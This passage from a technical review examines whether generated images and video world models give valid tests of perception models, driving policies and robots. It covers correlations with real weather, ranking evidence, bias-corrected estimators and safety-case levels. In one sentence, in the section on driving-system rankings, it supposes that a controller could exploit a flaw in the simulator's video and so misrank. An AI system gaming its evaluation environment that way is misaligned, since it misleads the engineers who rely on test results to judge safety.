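In a second test, Loiseau and colleagues checked whether the models detect objects they were never trained to recognise. A program chose a square in the lower three-quarters of a Cityscapes photograph, and Stable Diffusion painted in one of 42 objects outside the Cityscapes classes, such as a bathtub or a giraffe. A second segmentation tool then outlined the object.

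A model that has no class for bathtubs should at least be unsure about those pixels. The team measured uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model assigns to class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes seem equally likely. Across models, the entropy on painted objects correlated at 0.94 with the entropy on unusual objects in real photographs.

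The program made 23,040 images, from which people picked 656 realistic ones. The entropy correlation was the same for both sets. Standard measures of how well a model separates unknown objects from the rest of the scene correlated with the results on real images at around 0.8 for the selected images and somewhat less for the full set. Removing bad images by hand therefore improved the prediction for these measures.

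The models might have been reacting to traces of the inpainting instead of the objects. To check, the team inpainted ordinary cars. The models responded to these much as they do to real cars, and quite differently from their response to the unknown objects.

### Tests of fog that aren't about fog

The 656 selected images became part of a public benchmark, BRAVO. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 100 submissions, scored on real photographs and four sets of altered ones. Of the alterations, only the inpainted objects came from a text-conditioned diffusion model. The table gives the correlations between scores.

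| Altered images | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow | Real unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Light flares | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Random road and pavement backgrounds | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Inpainted objects | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The inpainted objects are the only altered images that predict performance on real unknown objects, which supports the finding from Valeo. They also correlate with weather because the score for this set includes ordinary segmentation as well as the detection of unknown objects.

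In the first three rows, scores with artificial raindrops predict scores in real fog better than they predict scores in real rain, and scores with light flares correlate at 0.94 with scores in real rain. These tests apparently measure a general robustness that helps in any bad weather, so a high correlation between scores in generated fog and real fog is weak evidence that the generator reproduces fog realistically. Stronger evidence would be that scores in generated fog predict scores in real fog better than scores in generated rain or snow do.

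Loiseau and colleagues found a similar effect when they used generated images to adjust the models' confidence to match their accuracy. The match improved on real images of rain for all 40 models, both when the generated images were made with rain prompts and when they showed many cities and kinds of weather but no rain.

Even simple filters can do well. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, applied 15 standard image filters to Cityscapes and compared the results with those on ACDC's real images. Scores on their artificial snow, which looks little like real snow, had a correlation of 0.867 with scores on real snow, about the same as Stable Diffusion's. The correlation was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night, which they simulated with a brightness filter. Loiseau and colleagues had obtained 0.70 with the same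 kind of filtered fog on other models, so the correlation evidently isn't a fixed property of a generator. For night, though, a diffusion model looks like a much better choice than a filter.

### Rankings of driving systems and robots

Evidence on complete driving systems is newer and much thinner than evidence on segmentation models, which don't steer a vehicle. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a video world model in which Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy. The company reports that the ranking of the six versions matched their ranking in real-vehicle tests on two problems, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one test scores good driving and the other counts errors.

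With six versions, the 95% intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98 in absolute value. If the two orders were identical, the ranking is stronger evidence than these intervals, because six items match a given order by chance only once in 720 times. But Xiaomi presents the two problems as examples, reports no results for others, and gives no failure rates for the generated or real drives.

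A simulator may also rank known versions of a controller correctly but misrank a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that this can happen to a simulator tuned on familiar controllers when the new one reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. For example, a planner that relies mainly on the car's own motion is hardly affected by badly drawn cars, so replacing it with one that depends on the images could reverse the ranking.

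Differences between generated and real drives could come from the images, the traffic or the physics. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of the images. The same policy drives the same scenes with the same traffic and physics, and only the source of the camera images changes, from a reconstruction of recorded scenes to a generative model. Any consistent difference in the driving must then come from the images. Since a reconstruction also differs from a real camera, this comparison shows how the generator changes the driving, but not which source gives the more realistic result.

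Robot researchers have begun to measure absolute error directly. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) reports a test of five video models with four policies that open and close drawers. For each policy, the error is the average difference between the generated and the real success rate on the two tasks:

E = ½ ( | S_open − R_open | + | S_close − R_close | ),

where S is the rate in the generated video and R the rate on a real robot. Each S rests on 18 attempts, so even a perfect video model would show an error of around 0.09 for a policy that succeeds half the time. The study's own model had the smallest error for every policy. Because the real rates came from separate trials, the study treats this as agreement on each policy's overall success, not on single attempts. RoboART's hardware trials also compared only overall rates.

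### One scene at a time

To check whether a particular failure on a generated image also occurs on a real one, a tester needs a generated image and a photograph of the same scene. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) proposes a measure for such pairs. If a detector performs poorly on an object in one image, it should also perform poorly on that object in the other.

Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, report a test of this kind from BMW and the Technical University of Munich. The team tested a VLM that describes a car's interior, for example whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The images were conventional 3D renderings of scenes that included both failures and passes. The team rebuilt 53 of these scenes in a real car with three volunteers, real luggage and a baby doll, which took up to six hours. They then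 compared the VLM's answers between the rendered and real versions on 12 features per scene.

For 89% of the features, the answers were right in both images or wrong in both. Most of this agreement may come from easy features that the system gets right both times, so the figure could be high even if few failures on generated images also occur on real ones. An invented set of 1,000 comparisons illustrates this.

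| | Wrong on the real image | Right on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the synthetic image | 20 | 80 |
| Right on the synthetic image | 30 | 870 |

The results on synthetic and real images agree in 890 of 1,000 cases (20 failures and 870 successes), or 89%. But only 20 of the 100 synthetic failures recur on real images, and the test misses 30 of the 50 real failures. The two figures to report are therefore the share of synthetic failures that recur and the share of real failures that the test finds.

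In the BMW study, the disagreements often involved the system misreading luggage behind the front seats or a black belt over a black shirt, where rendered and real images probably differ in contrast. Testers can use this pattern to decide which kinds of failure to check first in a real car.

The team also tried to make the renderings more realistic with text-driven image editors and ControlNet-based methods, but decided against them because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera's viewpoint. For diffusion-edited street scenes, the closest evidence comes from the study of open-vocabulary detectors, which found a moderate correlation between misses on generated and real obstacles. The effect of an obstacle's position thus carries over to some extent, but the objects were different, so the study didn't test the same failure.

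### From a list of failures to a risk on the road

Even if every failure were genuine, their number would not be a failure probability. The probability that a drive goes wrong is

P(fail) = Σ_c P(c) · P(fail | c),

where c runs over all driving conditions. P(c) is the share of drives in that condition, and P(fail | c) is the failure rate within it. Generated tests can at best estimate the second factor. The first has to come from traffic and weather records, because a tester decides how many images of each condition to make.

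In this invented example, a tester runs 1,000 generated drives in each of three conditions, and the generated failure rates happen to match the real ones exactly.

| Condition | Share of real drives | Failure rate | Failures found | Share of failures found | Share of failures on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89.9% | 1% | 10 | 2% | 66% |
| Rain | 10% | 4% | 40 | 6% | 29% |
| Dust storm | 0.1% | 60% | 600 | 92% | 4% |

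The real failure probability is

0.899 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0136,

or about 1.4%. Dividing the 650 failures by the 3,000 tests would give 22%. The dust storm fills the test report, but eliminating all dust-storm failures would reduce failures on the road by only 4%, while halving the failure rate in clear weather would reduce them by a third.

The conclusion depends on how good the controller is. If its failure rates in clear weather and rain were 1,000 times lower, dust storms would account for 98% of the remaining failures. Rare conditions therefore deserve more attention as a controller gets better at ordinary driving. Severity also matters, since hitting a cyclist is worse than drifting over a lane marking on an empty road.

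A search makes the count even harder to interpret. In the BMW study, the same system got at least one feature wrong in 62% of scenes chosen by a search algorithm and in 30% of scenes chosen at random. Neither figure gives the error rate for an average journey, because the way real passengers sit isn't random.

Invalid images distort low failure rates the most. A human check found that 5.9% of the images accepted by the road validator were invalid. If each invalid image caused a false failure, a controller that really fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 6.8% of the time, while one that fails 60% of the time would appear to fail 62%. With a good controller, all the reported failures can be false, as were all the inspected failures of the green-light rule S3.

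The sum also has to include conditions that nobody listed. If 2% of drives take place in conditions missing from the tests, those drives could add as much as two percentage points to P(fail).

### Correcting the estimate with real drives

A limited number of real drives can correct a simulator's absolute error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use pairs in which the same scenario has both a real result F and a simulated result G, together with many scenarios that have only a simulated result G′. Their estimate of the real average is

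(average of F) − β · (average of G) + β · (average of G′).

The weight β reflects how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. Suppose that a car fails on 6% of 100 real drives, that the simulator predicts failures on 20% of the same drives and on 24% of 1,000 others, and that β is 0.5. The estimated failure rate is 6 − (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 24) = 8%. The simulator's overprediction cancels out, and only the difference between its predicted rates for the two sets of drives changes the result.

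With n pairs and k extra simulated scenarios, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

of what the real drives alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Luo and colleagues applied this to NVIDIA's driving data, with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real runs and 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real runs would have. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator added almost nothing until the team trained a small model to translate its results.

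The method of Luo and colleagues needs real drives in the condition being tested, but testers use text prompts to generate dust storms because they have no such drives. Luo and colleagues also estimate averages rather than the rare, severe events that matter most for safety. They assume that the scenarios are a random sample of real driving, but a failure search deliberately selects scenarios in which the controller fails.

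### What a safety case could use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 21448, one of the main standards for automated driving, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that occur even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian in glare. Song and colleagues say that testing under the standard aims to cover all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones. They add that the European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use.

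That requirement is difficult to meet with a generative model. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) observe that testing in simulation normally uses a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted controller, but a video world model is itself unverified. They propose five levels of evidence, each building on the one below.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
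|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different driving commands produce correspondingly different video |
| L2 | The model reacts realistically within declared conditions and up to a declared length, and refuses anything outside them |
| L3 | The developer can tell the simulator's failures from the controller's |
| L4 | Within the declared conditions, simulated results correlate with real ones |

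The team tried the lower levels on two driving world models, Vista and Epona, with 400 clips and eight manoeuvres. Vista's video was more realistic by the usual measure, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing. Vista's average path error stayed within half a lane width for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds, both too short for most traffic conflicts to develop. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but in this comparison the more realistic video did not follow commands more accurately, so realism alone doesn't necessarily make a better test.

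L4 is still too weak for some claims. A correlation can justify choosing version B over version A, but it can hold even when every failure rate is wrong by a factor of two, as with the three invented models above. A safety case that states a failure rate also needs a measurement of the error in that rate and enough real drives to support it. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one drive in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real drives without a failure, and passes on generated images can't simply count towards that total.

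Generated tests are better suited to an earlier step in the SOTIF process, the search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard. Loiseau and colleagues likewise recommend their method as a first step to filter out weak prototypes before real testing. If a braking system fails on generated images of white vans in low sun, engineers can list that combination in the safety case as a suspected triggering condition, then look for it in recorded drives or recreate it on a test track. If the failure occurs there, it counts as real whatever the quality of the generated images. If it doesn't, they have another example of where the generator is wrong, but a few successful runs on the track are not enough to remove the condition from the list.
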